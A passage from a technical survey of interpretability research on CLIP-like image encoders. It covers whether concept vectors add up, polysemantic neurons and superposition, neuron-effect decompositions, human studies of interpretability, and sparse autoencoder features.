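Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tested pictures instead of captions. They used CLEVR scenes containing one object, which had one of three colours and one of three shapes, and photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes. They averaged the embeddings of all pictures of red objects to get the vector for "red", and made vectors for combinations such as "red sphere" in the same way. They also ran a test on written facts.

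They scored every picture by its cosine similarity with each vector. They then used a linear model to detect red spheres from only the scores for the separate concepts. Average precision is 1 when every red sphere ranks above every other picture. With vectors made from the labels, average precision was 1.000 for the coloured shapes (0.971 in the paper's text) and 0.808 for birds. So the parts predict the combination almost perfectly in simple scenes and less well in photographs. However, the test only measures ranking, and a picture can rank first without its embedding being close to the sum of the concept vectors.

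Researchers often have no labels and must use an algorithm to find the concepts. Stein and colleagues ran the same test on vectors from several such methods:

| Source of the vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.780 | 0.629 |
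| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 |
| Stein and colleagues' own method | 1.000 | 0.648 |

A method can find a vector for each concept even if those vectors don't combine correctly when added. For example, a happiness vector that points slightly towards the vector for one person, Ben, may still separate every happy face from every sad one. But adding it to the vector for another person, Ana, cancels part of Ana's vector. The usual tests miss this fault because they only check whether a concept vector separates examples of the concept from other examples.

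The labelled vectors had a pattern that the common methods don't look for. Colours were roughly at right angles to shapes, while different colours were not at right angles to each other. Principal component analysis puts all its directions at right angles, including ones for red and blue. Clustering and dictionary learning don't impose right angles anywhere, so a colour vector can pick up some shape. (Part of the pattern follows from subtracting the mean: three equally long vectors that sum to zero must be 120 degrees apart.)

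Stein and colleagues' method finds a subspace in which the embeddings form clear clusters and treats the cluster centres as the values of one attribute. It then removes that subspace from the embeddings and repeats the process, so different attributes are at right angles by construction. The method matched the labels on coloured shapes but did no better than principal component analysis on birds, so right angles aren't enough to recover the concepts people have in mind.

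The mathematical argument for the right angles assumes that the vectors for combined concepts are drawn at random in a high-dimensional space, where almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. It does not explain why training would produce concepts whose vectors add up.

### Adding concepts on a curved surface

It is harder to test whether concept vectors add up in image embeddings than in caption embeddings. A caption can describe a blue dog, but photographs of one are rare, and a photograph of a red car also contains a road, a sky and perhaps a driver. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for image collections with missing combinations and extra content. It averages over the combinations that exist and gives more weight to the photographs that CLIP matches best with their labels.

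They also changed how the vectors add. Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and the sum of two of them usually lies off it. The method flattens the sphere around the average embedding μ, much as a map flattens part of the globe, and adds the concept vectors on the flat map. It then wraps the sum *w* back onto the sphere:

*u* = cos(|*w*|) μ + sin(|*w*|) *w*/|*w*|.

For a small *w*, this is almost the same as ordinary addition, so curvature matters more when the embeddings are spread out. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text*, CelebA's photographs lie 43 degrees from their centre on average, and its captions 23 degrees. This may be one reason ordinary addition worked well for captions, although for the shoes in UT-Zappos the captions are more spread out than the photographs.

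The researchers built a vector for every attribute-object pair, including pairs absent from the training photographs, then used the vectors to label new photographs. They compared this method with matching the photographs to captions, in both CLIP and MERU, a similar model whose embeddings lie on a hyperboloid, a different curved surface from CLIP's.

| Model and dataset | Unseen pairs, matching with captions | Unseen pairs, curved sums of image vectors |
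|---|---|---|
| CLIP, UT-Zappos | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| CLIP, MIT-States | 45.3% | 36.1% |
| MERU, UT-Zappos | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| MERU, MIT-States | 27.0% | 25.3% |

The sums did better on shoes and worse on MIT-States. This comparison reflects more than addition, because the image vectors benefit from training photographs of the same kinds of shoe, while the captions depend on how well CLIP handles terms such as "nubuck". Comparing curved with straight sums is fairer, since both use the same photographs. In MERU, straight sums reached only 21.8% on shoes and 19.1% on MIT-States. Berasi and colleagues report that curved sums also did better in CLIP.

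When the researchers turned sums into pictures with an image generator, some failed. "Tiger" plus "horse" came out close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" close to a bear. The vector for "boat" seemed to include water. Averaging produces this kind of error when the photographs lack some combinations. If every photograph of a boat shows water, the average for boats includes water. Similarly, if a collection had only sad photographs of Ana, her vector would include some sadness, and adding happiness would not give happy Ana.

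*Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) applies the geometric approach to both flat and hyperbolic models. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), Peirone, Pistilli and Senouf argue that splitting each image into concepts separately misses how concepts relate across images. Their training method preserves those relations but slightly reduces the model's original performance.

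*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compared vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape in three newer models, including Gemma. In all three, the similarities between the vectors split cleanly into a colour part and a shape part. The study also provides causal evidence, because adding one colour vector to the activations changed the colour the model perceived, whatever the object's shape.

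### Why reliable generalisation requires addition

These studies measured whether concepts add up. The 2026 theorem on compositional generalisation by Uselis and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, addresses whether concepts have to add up. They consider a fixed encoder, train a linear classifier for each concept on some of the possible combinations, and set three requirements.

- **Divisibility:** the classifiers must leave room for every combination. Some region of the embedding space has to count as "Ana" and "happy" at once, another as "Ana" and "sad", and so on.
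- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must label all the others correctly.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to every picture.

Transferability already implies divisibility, but the researchers list divisibility separately because it determines how many dimensions the embedding needs.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each and two kinds of training set. The first kind is any selection of just over half the combinations, which guarantees at least one example of every value. The second kind has one starting combination, plus one more for each concept with only that concept changed. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, of which the first kind contains 513 and the second contains 11. If the two concepts are person (Ana or Ben) and emotion (one of two), both kinds amount to any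 three of the four combinations.

Under these conditions, the embeddings must be exact sums of one vector per concept, and the shifts for different concepts must be at right angles. The proof relies on the known result that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches the boundary with the widest margin when the loss is the standard classification loss and the data are separable. This boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes.

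In the two-dimensional example, the sums of the parts, (6, 5), (6, 1), (2, 5) and (2, 1), form a rectangle. If we leave out any one corner, the widest-margin boundary between Ana and Ben is the vertical line where the first entry is 4, which puts the missing corner on the correct side.

The actual embeddings included an interaction. If we leave out sad Ben, the remaining points are (7, 5) and (5, 1) for Ana and (1, 5) for Ben. The boundary now tilts, so sad Ben, at (3, 1), falls on Ana's side. The classifier labels him as Ana even though sums explain 89% of the variance.

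A classifier can also fail on a new combination when concepts add exactly but their directions aren't at right angles. Suppose the embeddings are (7, 5) and (5, 1) for happy and sad Ana, and (3, 5) and (1, 1) for happy and sad Ben. Happiness adds exactly (2, 4) for both people, but the four points form a slanted parallelogram. If happy Ben is left out of training, the boundary between Ana and Ben is the vertical line where the first entry is 3. Happy Ben lies exactly on that line, so the classifier can't identify him.

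The general proof goes as follows.

1. Stability means that every permitted training set must give the same boundary for a concept.
2. For any combination, there is a small training set in which it is the only example of its value. That lone example must lie exactly on the edge of the margin.
3. Since this is true of every combination, all pictures of Ana must be equally far from the boundary, whatever their other concepts, and so must all pictures of Ben.
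4. The closest points of the two classes then turn out to be pairs that differ in only one concept. Changing Ana to Ben therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, perpendicular to the boundary. This gives exact addition.
5. Changing the emotion must leave the distance from the Ana–Ben boundary unchanged, so its shift must run parallel to that boundary. This gives the right angles.

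The researchers also proved the converse: exact sums with right angles are enough for generalisation in this setting.

### How many dimensions concepts need

Their second result is that linear classifiers can read *k* concepts in every combination only if the space has at least *k* dimensions. Each yes-or-no concept divides the space with one flat boundary. Three lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. The same counting argument works for any number of concepts.

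The minimum number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many values each concept has. A hundred people and 20 expressions are only two concepts, so in principle two dimensions could hold all 2,000 combinations, with people along one axis and expressions along the other. The classifiers would need very precise boundaries between neighbouring people. A stricter design, in which every correct label gets the same high score and every wrong label the same low one, needs 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions for *k* concepts with *n* values each. Two concepts with 20 values each would need 39 dimensions.

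If a group photograph can show both Ana and Ben, each person is a separate yes-or-no concept and needs a separate dimension. RN50x4's 640-dimensional embedding would then be too small to represent every possible grouping of a thousand people. But CLIP never has to deal with most of those groupings, so it can recognise more people than the bound suggests.

### Measuring addition in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

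Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing encoders come to this ideal. They tested many versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss) and DINO, a family of image encoders trained without captions. Their main tests used three datasets that each include a picture of every combination.

| Dataset | Pictures | Concepts and number of values |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | 39,168 | Animal (68), background (64), size (3), texture (3) |
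| dSprites | 180,000 | Colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) |
| MPI3D | 64,800 | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal axis (10), vertical axis (10) |

They found the concept vectors by averaging and calculated the explained variance as in the example above, with two adjustments. First, they kept only the part of the embedding that linear classifiers use to recognise the listed concepts. Then they rescaled it so that every direction varied equally, which is called whitening. Without whitening, one strong concept can keep the explained variance high even when the embedding doesn't represent another. In an artificial case where the embedding contained nothing about the second concept, the explained variance was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

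The sums explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance in the trained encoders, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines. The ranges overlap because the baseline differs between datasets, but within each dataset every trained encoder scored higher than the baseline. DINO's scores were similar to CLIP's, so a model doesn't need captions to develop this structure.

Vectors for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, or about 83 to 85 degrees, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Between values of the same concept, such as two sizes, it was 0.53 to 0.55. Training therefore moves the concepts towards the predicted arrangement, although two random directions in a space this large would typically be even closer to perpendicular.

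Many concepts, including position and orientation, needed only a few dimensions, and the six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a line. Concepts with unordered values, such as the kind of animal, needed more. If the pattern holds for faces, identity should also need more dimensions, and emotion, which has axes of valence and arousal, should need fewer.

Finally, the researchers trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Encoders whose embeddings were closer to sums were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three datasets. The correlation held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

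This fits the theorem but doesn't establish that additive embeddings cause better generalisation. An encoder that picks up size and texture more clearly could score higher on both measures for that reason alone. Many of the encoders are also closely related, such as different sizes of SigLIP, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

### The part that sums don't explain

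Roughly half the measured variance remains unexplained, and it is unlikely to be noise. PUG-Animal and dSprites have exactly one picture per combination of the listed concepts, so nothing else varies, and the variance the sums don't explain must depend on how those concepts combine. For instance, an animal's texture may be harder to make out against some backgrounds. In a related test, the pictures that fitted the sums best were mostly clean scenes with an easily visible animal. MPI3D consists of real photographs, so camera noise may contribute to the unexplained variance there.

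Uselis and colleagues found that the unexplained part was spread over many directions, with none dominating, and concluded that it has no particular structure. That conclusion may be too strong, because the 68 animals and 64 backgrounds alone allow 67 × 63 = 4,221 independent interactions, and there is no reason to expect these to lie along only a few directions. The study of binding also showed that what remains after subtracting the individual concepts can still identify whole objects.

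Whitening also complicates the figure because it gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. "Half the variance" therefore doesn't mean half of what determines CLIP's answers.

A score this far from 1 would be impossible if the encoders met all three requirements exactly. But the requirements are strict. For stability, a classifier must give identical probabilities whichever permitted training set is used, whereas people usually care only whether the labels are right. Without stability, classifiers can label every combination correctly even when the embeddings are far from sums. The researchers constructed examples with perfect accuracy and an explained variance as low as 0.32. They suggest replacing exact stability with an approximate version, which might allow some interaction, but the amount can't be determined from the current theorem.

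The theorem's other assumptions also differ from practice. It covers concepts with two values, while the tests used concepts with up to 68. It also assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the classifiers are retrained, whereas CLIP's developers train the encoder once, on one collection of captions and images. When the researchers trained small networks from scratch on artificial data, sums and right angles did emerge, especially as the number of concepts grew.

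The tests also favour concepts that are easy to separate. In dSprites, a program can move a heart to the left without changing its colour. To test concepts that are harder to separate, the researchers used ImageNet-AO, whose pictures are labelled with an adjective and a noun. They chose 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, but had only 3,243 pictures, so many of the 6,400 possible pairs had none. Simple averages would have mixed the concepts, as with boats and water, so the researchers solved for all the concept vectors at once. More additive encoders were again more accurate. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the average similarity was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, 0.10 between nouns and 0.14 between adjectives, a much smaller contrast than in the main tests.

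None of these datasets combines people with emotions. Hair colour and gender in CelebA come closest, and neither is a person's identity or expression.

The photographs of actors that Colón and colleagues used would allow a direct test of whether concept vectors add up. Researchers could leave out some pairings of actor and expression, calculate a vector for each actor and each expression from CLIP's embeddings of the remaining photographs, and measure how far the sums are from the embeddings of the photographs they left out.

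## Why one neuron can carry several concepts, and the search for a better unit

Researchers need labelled pictures to calculate a concept vector, so they can only find concepts they thought of in advance. Another line of research starts from a neuron and searches for the concepts that explain its activations, and often one concept isn't enough. Even in the layer where OpenAI's researchers found the person neurons, they judged 18% of the neurons they checked to be polysemantic.

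### Describing a neuron with a logical formula

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) automatically described neurons by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet that recognises scenes. They used photographs labelled with the exact locations of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours.

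They counted a neuron as active only at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. They then compared those positions with the ones that show a concept:

overlap = (positions where the neuron is active and the concept appears) / (positions where at least one of these is true).

The score is 1 if the two sets of positions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A formula such as "water OR river", which covers every position that shows either one, gets a score the same way.

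There are far too many formulas to try, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, scores the longer formulas and keeps the ten best again, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

For neuron 483, "water" alone scored 0.14 and "river" 0.08. "Water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16, so the neuron seems to respond more strongly to water that isn't blue.

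A score of 0.16 looks low, and the average was even lower, at 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Low scores don't prove that a neuron mixes concepts, because they are partly due to the strict cut-off. If water covered 3% of all positions, a neuron active at 0.5% of them could score at most 0.17 for "water", even if it never responded to anything else.

An "or" in the formula doesn't prove that a neuron carries several concepts either. The best single concept for neuron 106 was "bullring", but its ten-concept formula listed pitches, courts and baseball fields, so it responds to sports fields in general. Another neuron had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These seemingly unrelated objects all have vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for.

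Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 neurons by hand:

| What the neuron responded to | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Concepts with related meanings, such as kinds of tower | 50 |
| A visual pattern shared by things with unrelated names, such as vertical rails | 28 |
| A narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 |

By this count, 31% of the neurons joined unrelated concepts. A neuron's placement in the second row or the last depends on whether the person inspecting it notices the shared pattern.

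The formulas also can't show whether a neuron's responses to a person and an emotion are additive. The additive neuron from the first section had activations of 5 for happy Ana, 3 for sad Ana, 2 for happy Ben and 0 for sad Ben. These same activations give the formula "Ana AND happy" with a cut-off of 4, "Ana" with a cut-off of 2.5, and "Ana OR happy" with a cut-off of 1.

### Better formulas, 2023 to 2026

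Describing more of a neuron's activation range can reduce the dependence on a cut-off. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) grouped each neuron's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. This could reveal cases like OpenAI's neuron for the word "Ghana", which responded to national symbols at high activations but mostly to people at medium ones.

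Hand-marked photographs were another limit, since nobody can find a concept that the dataset leaves out. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human markings with those of a segmentation model, which marks where any concept on a user's list appears. They compared the two sets of markings on 512 neurons of a scene-recognition ResNet. The average overlap was 0.219 with human markings and 0.212 with the model's in the lowest range of activations, and 0.070 and 0.079 in the highest. A user could now add "smile" or "beard" to the list, although a formula for a named person would need a segmentation model that recognises that person.

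Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards partial formulas that would have improved with further extension. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find it. For each partial formula, their program calculates the highest overlap that any extension could reach. It drops the partial formula only if this maximum is below an overlap that another formula is certain to reach.

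On the dataset with the most overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The best formulas increased overlap only slightly, for example from an average of 0.073 to 0.077 for the affected ResNet neurons.

The new formulas sometimes differed more in meaning than in score. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The exact search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which includes them. Both formulas had the same overlap because no photograph in the dataset showed a ball pit in a dining room. Claims about how a neuron responds to a combination need pictures of that combination, and readers can't tell from the formula alone whether the dataset had any.

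These studies all used convolutional networks trained to recognise scenes or objects, so the percentages don't apply directly to CLIP.

### Superposition

A network might mix unrelated concepts in one neuron because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit them all in by representing each concept as a direction across several neurons and allowing the directions to overlap.

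Suppose a layer has four neurons and needs to represent six concepts. Each concept can have its own pair of neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Umbrella | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beach | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron is now polysemantic. Neuron 1, for example, responds to Ana, umbrellas and dogs. This causes no confusion as long as each picture contains only one of the six concepts, because each concept activates a different pattern of neurons.

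Pictures that combine concepts are harder to tell apart. If activations add, a picture of Ana with Ben gives 1 for every neuron, and so does a picture of a dog on a beach. The code can't distinguish the two pictures, even though every neuron is perfectly additive. Superposition works best when most concepts are absent from most pictures. More neurons also help, because they make room for many directions that barely overlap.

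This affects how to interpret a person neuron's response to a mixture of concepts. A researcher who had tested neuron 1 only on portraits might call it the Ana neuron. Adding a dog to Ana's photograph would raise its activation from 1 to 2, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that dogs are evidence for Ana.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even if it has exactly as many concepts as neurons, because the network could spread each concept over several neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several concepts, but the right weighted sums of neurons would separate them perfectly.

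### Neurons for colours, shapes and positions

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for a link between superposition and CLIP's trouble with matching attributes to objects. They made 500 simple pictures, each with one to five shapes. The pictures varied in 16 features, made up of five kinds of shape, six colours and five positions. They recorded the activations of 24,576 units in a vision-transformer CLIP and found the 30 pictures that activated each unit most. They counted a unit as selective if a few of the features appeared much more often than the rest in those 30 pictures.

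One unit in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the color pink. Its activation stayed low on pictures without any of its preferred features. The researchers took such units as evidence of superposition. But they recorded the outputs of the MLPs, and each output is a weighted sum of the neurons inside, so an output could mix concepts even if the individual neurons didn't.

The researchers then gave every pair of features a superposition score. Pairs with higher scores had CLIP embeddings that were closer together and easier to confuse. The researchers called the correlation weak, although their conclusion describes superposition as "a key bottleneck" for matching objects with attributes.

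The score can't support that conclusion. For each unit, it adds the two features' shares of feature appearances, then sums the results over 1,000 units. A hundred units that respond only to circles and a hundred that respond only to squares would therefore give the same total as two hundred that respond equally to both. The measure of confusion also tests whether features can be told apart, not whether CLIP represents which colour belongs to which shape. The study shows that some units respond to several simple features, but not that this causes binding errors.

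### Following a neuron's effect to the embedding

Researchers can also describe a neuron by its effect on CLIP's output, which Gandelsman and colleagues studied in vision transformers. As explained in the first section, the MLPs' direct contribution to the embedding hardly varies between pictures, and other neurons compensate when researchers switch one off.

The researchers therefore calculated the neuron's second-order effect, the part that passes through one later attention layer and then goes straight to the output. Leaving out some normalisation steps, it works like this:

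1. On token *i*, the neuron has an activation *p*ᵢ and adds *p*ᵢ*w* to the token's vector, where *w* is fixed after training.
2. A later attention head *h* gives that token a share of attention *a*ₕᵢ, multiplies its vector by a fixed matrix *W*ₕ and adds the result to the class token.
3. A fixed projection *P* turns the class token into the embedding.

The contribution through one head is therefore

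(*a*ₕ₁*p*₁ + *a*ₕ₂*p*₂ + …) × *PW*ₕ*w*,

and the second-order effect is the sum over all heads in the later layers. The part in brackets is a single number that depends on the picture. The rest is a fixed vector, so each head can only move the embedding along one line.

To compare this with switching neurons off, the researchers ran two tests on all the neurons in layer 9 of a twelve-layer model. When they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and let the change affect the later layers, ImageNet accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they averaged only the second-order effects and held everything else fixed, it fell to 29.6%. The later layers had evidently compensated in the first test. The lower figure measures how much of the output came through second-order routes, and it doesn't predict how the network would perform without the neurons.

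Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of pictures. Replacing the effect with its average hardly changed accuracy when done on all the other pictures, but lowered it considerably when done on the 100 pictures where the effect was largest.

A neuron's second-order effect acts through many attention heads, so it could point in a different direction for every picture. In layer 9, one direction per neuron explained 48.2% of the variance in these effects, compared with 11.0% for the effects measured by switching neurons off. Replacing every neuron's second-order effect with its component along that direction barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. The other 51.8% of the variance may matter more for judgements that ImageNet doesn't test, such as who is in a picture or how they look.

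### Describing the direction in words

The direction lies in the space that images and text share, so the researchers could approximate it with a weighted sum of text embeddings. For the texts, they tried both common English words and about 28,000 picture descriptions written by ChatGPT. An algorithm then selected a limited number of texts for each neuron.

The leading words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Its leading descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. A neuron with a single direction can therefore represent several concepts, because that direction can point partly towards each of them.

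Four texts are enough for a readable label, but they approximate the neuron's direction poorly. Accuracy came close to the original only with 128 texts per neuron. An algorithm can approximate almost any direction if it has enough texts, so a good fit doesn't mean that each text names something the neuron responds to.

A test on new pictures gives better evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues used the texts to find concepts that shared neurons with the wrong answer, and had an image generator add those concepts to a scene. For example, they made pictures of dogs meant to make CLIP choose "deer" over "dog". On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7% of the pictures, compared with 0.3% when the texts came from randomly chosen neurons and 3.3% when the words were chosen because their embeddings favoured "deer" over "dog". The success rate was only 5.7% for ships meant to pass for trucks, but every other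 method they tried scored zero on that task.

The researchers acknowledge that their calculation leaves out a neuron's effects on other neurons and on where later heads direct their attention. They suggest that a neuron that pushes the embedding towards "dog" may become inactive when another pushes it towards "frog". Their sum of separate effects wouldn't include this interaction between the two concepts.

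### Neurons and attention heads in ResNets

CLIP's ResNets need a different calculation because ReLU follows every block. Bu and Gandelsman started after the last block, where only attention pooling remains, and divided each neuron's contribution among the pooling heads. For neuron *n* and head *h*, the contribution is

(*a*ₕ₁*z*₁ + *a*ₕ₂*z*₂ + …) × *W*ₙₕ,

where *z*ᵢ is the neuron's activation at position *i*, *a*ₕᵢ is the head's attention to that position and *W*ₙₕ is a fixed vector.

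For each pair of neuron and head, the formula multiplies a fixed vector by a number, so the result always lies along the same line. This is why a single direction was enough for each pair in the accuracy test described earlier.

The pairs made some neurons easier to describe. The top words for the router neuron mentioned earlier did not suggest routers, but the top word for its pair with head 35 was "routers". Pairing helped less with a neuron that responded to people. The neuron's own top words included "smileys" and "masterpieces". The top word for its pair with head 46 was "cnn", followed by "cto" and "varsity" with minus signs, which is hardly clearer.

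Most pairs contribute little. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the most important 20% and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Some pairs still responded to several unrelated things. Many more pairs than neurons had top pictures that looked alike, but there are also many more pairs in total.

### Asking people what a neuron responds to

The researchers who find a neuron usually decide whether it has a clear meaning, and they have seen many more of the pictures used to interpret neurons than most people have. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had outsiders judge instead. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen neurons from nine models, including a CLIP ResNet and a CLIP vision transformer.

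Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did, then decided which of two new pictures activated it more. People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. In both CLIP models, neurons in later layers were easier to understand than those in earlier ones, which fits OpenAI's success in the last layer.

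The 80% accuracy came from the easiest version of the test, where the two new pictures were the ones that activated the neuron most and least in the whole dataset. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme pictures for two models, including the CLIP ResNet. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the new pictures came from the 99th percentile of activation. People had apparently learned to recognise the pictures that activate a neuron most without learning how it responds to other pictures.

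Generated images, known as feature visualisations, helped participants even less than photographs did, and accuracy fell nearly to chance in the harder test. OpenAI relied partly on such images to label its neurons, although it used a more elaborate method and checked the labels in other ways.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can score above chance on the test without seeing examples that strongly activate the neuron. They replaced those examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about a neuron. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could sometimes rule out one picture that resembled the weakly activating examples.

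These new baselines reverse the ranking of the two models. The ResNet scored higher in the original study, 83% to the transformer's 80%, but it gained 23 points over its baseline, while the transformer gained about 26.

Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, using two tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong picture. In one, people clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described in their own words what the examples had in common. The researchers analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people.

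| Model | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The agreement score is the average cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. CLIP's features clearly had some meaning to people, but people understood them less well than those of a similar-sized model trained on category labels. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which came last on both measures in the table.

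The researchers chose the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet's categories, which may have favoured the model trained on labels. Models also scored higher when their features responded to a small area of the picture. A feature for a mood that affects a whole scene, or for a politician together with his flags and slogans, has no single place to click, so it could score badly even if its meaning were clear.

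Such tests are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to judge two features of an image encoder, one for bare branches and one for water. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students each spent about two hours answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature or neuron was interpretable.

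### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer packs many concepts into overlapping directions, a researcher can try to recover the directions and use them instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It takes a vector *v* of activations from CLIP, which stays unchanged, and calculates a longer list of feature activations:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*v* − *b*)).

It then tries to rebuild the original vector as a sum:

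*v* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The matrix *E*, the vector *b* and the directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are all learned. Training lowers the loss

|*v* − rebuilt *v*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector. The second penalises large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the *K* strongest features.

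*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests this method on a CLIP vision transformer. The researchers trained the autoencoders on ImageNet pictures, with *K* set to 20 in most experiments. The number of features varied between 1 and 64 times the length of CLIP's vector.

### Whether features are purer than neurons

The same study introduced a purity score, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. The score averages the similarity of every pair of pictures, as measured by a separate image encoder, DINOv2, and gives more weight to pairs where both pictures strongly activate the feature.

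Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots and 0.1 for one of a ruler. The weights are 0.8 for the parrot pair and 0.1 and 0.08 for the other two pairs. If the parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and the ruler photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot photograph, the score is about 0.75.

The researchers checked the score by asking 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of pictures looked more alike. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

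In CLIP's output, the purest original coordinate scored 0.01. When the better kind of autoencoder had as many features as there were coordinates, its purest feature scored 0.82, and about 90% of its features beat the original coordinates. With 64 times as many features, the highest score reached 1.00. Since the autoencoder helped so much even without extra features, overcrowding can't be the only reason the coordinates looked mixed.

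However, the comparison exaggerates the gain, because the large gap comes partly from sparseness itself. The score rescales each coordinate so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. An original coordinate takes positive and negative values, so an ordinary picture ends up at about 0.5 and counts substantially. This brings the coordinate's score close to the average similarity of random pictures. A sparse feature is zero for most pictures, so those pictures don't count.

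The "neurons" in this comparison are also entries of CLIP's embedding or of the vectors passed between layers, not neurons inside the MLPs, and they don't resemble the post-ReLU neurons in OpenAI's ResNets. The study doesn't show that a sparse feature would be purer than the Trump neuron. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closer to that question by comparing neurons with features, which people found more interpretable, but it doesn't single out neurons for people.

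According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), the purity score also depends strongly on the encoder used to measure similarity. Some encoders place all their embeddings in a narrow range of directions, which makes even unrelated pictures seem alike and inflates the scores. Purity scores from different encoders therefore can't be compared.

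Features for images also seem less pure than features for text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports average scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at layer 15 of what appears to be Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers in text. The paper suggests this is because autoencoders treat neighbouring patches of an image separately, even when they belong to one object.

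### What the features leave out

The rebuilt vectors are only approximations. With *K* set to 20, the features explained 66.8% of the variance in the original vectors. This rose to 74.9% with 50 features and fell to 31.3% with one, although the features were purer when fewer were allowed. The most useful versions therefore leave out a quarter to a third of the variance, which could include what distinguishes two similar people or expressions.

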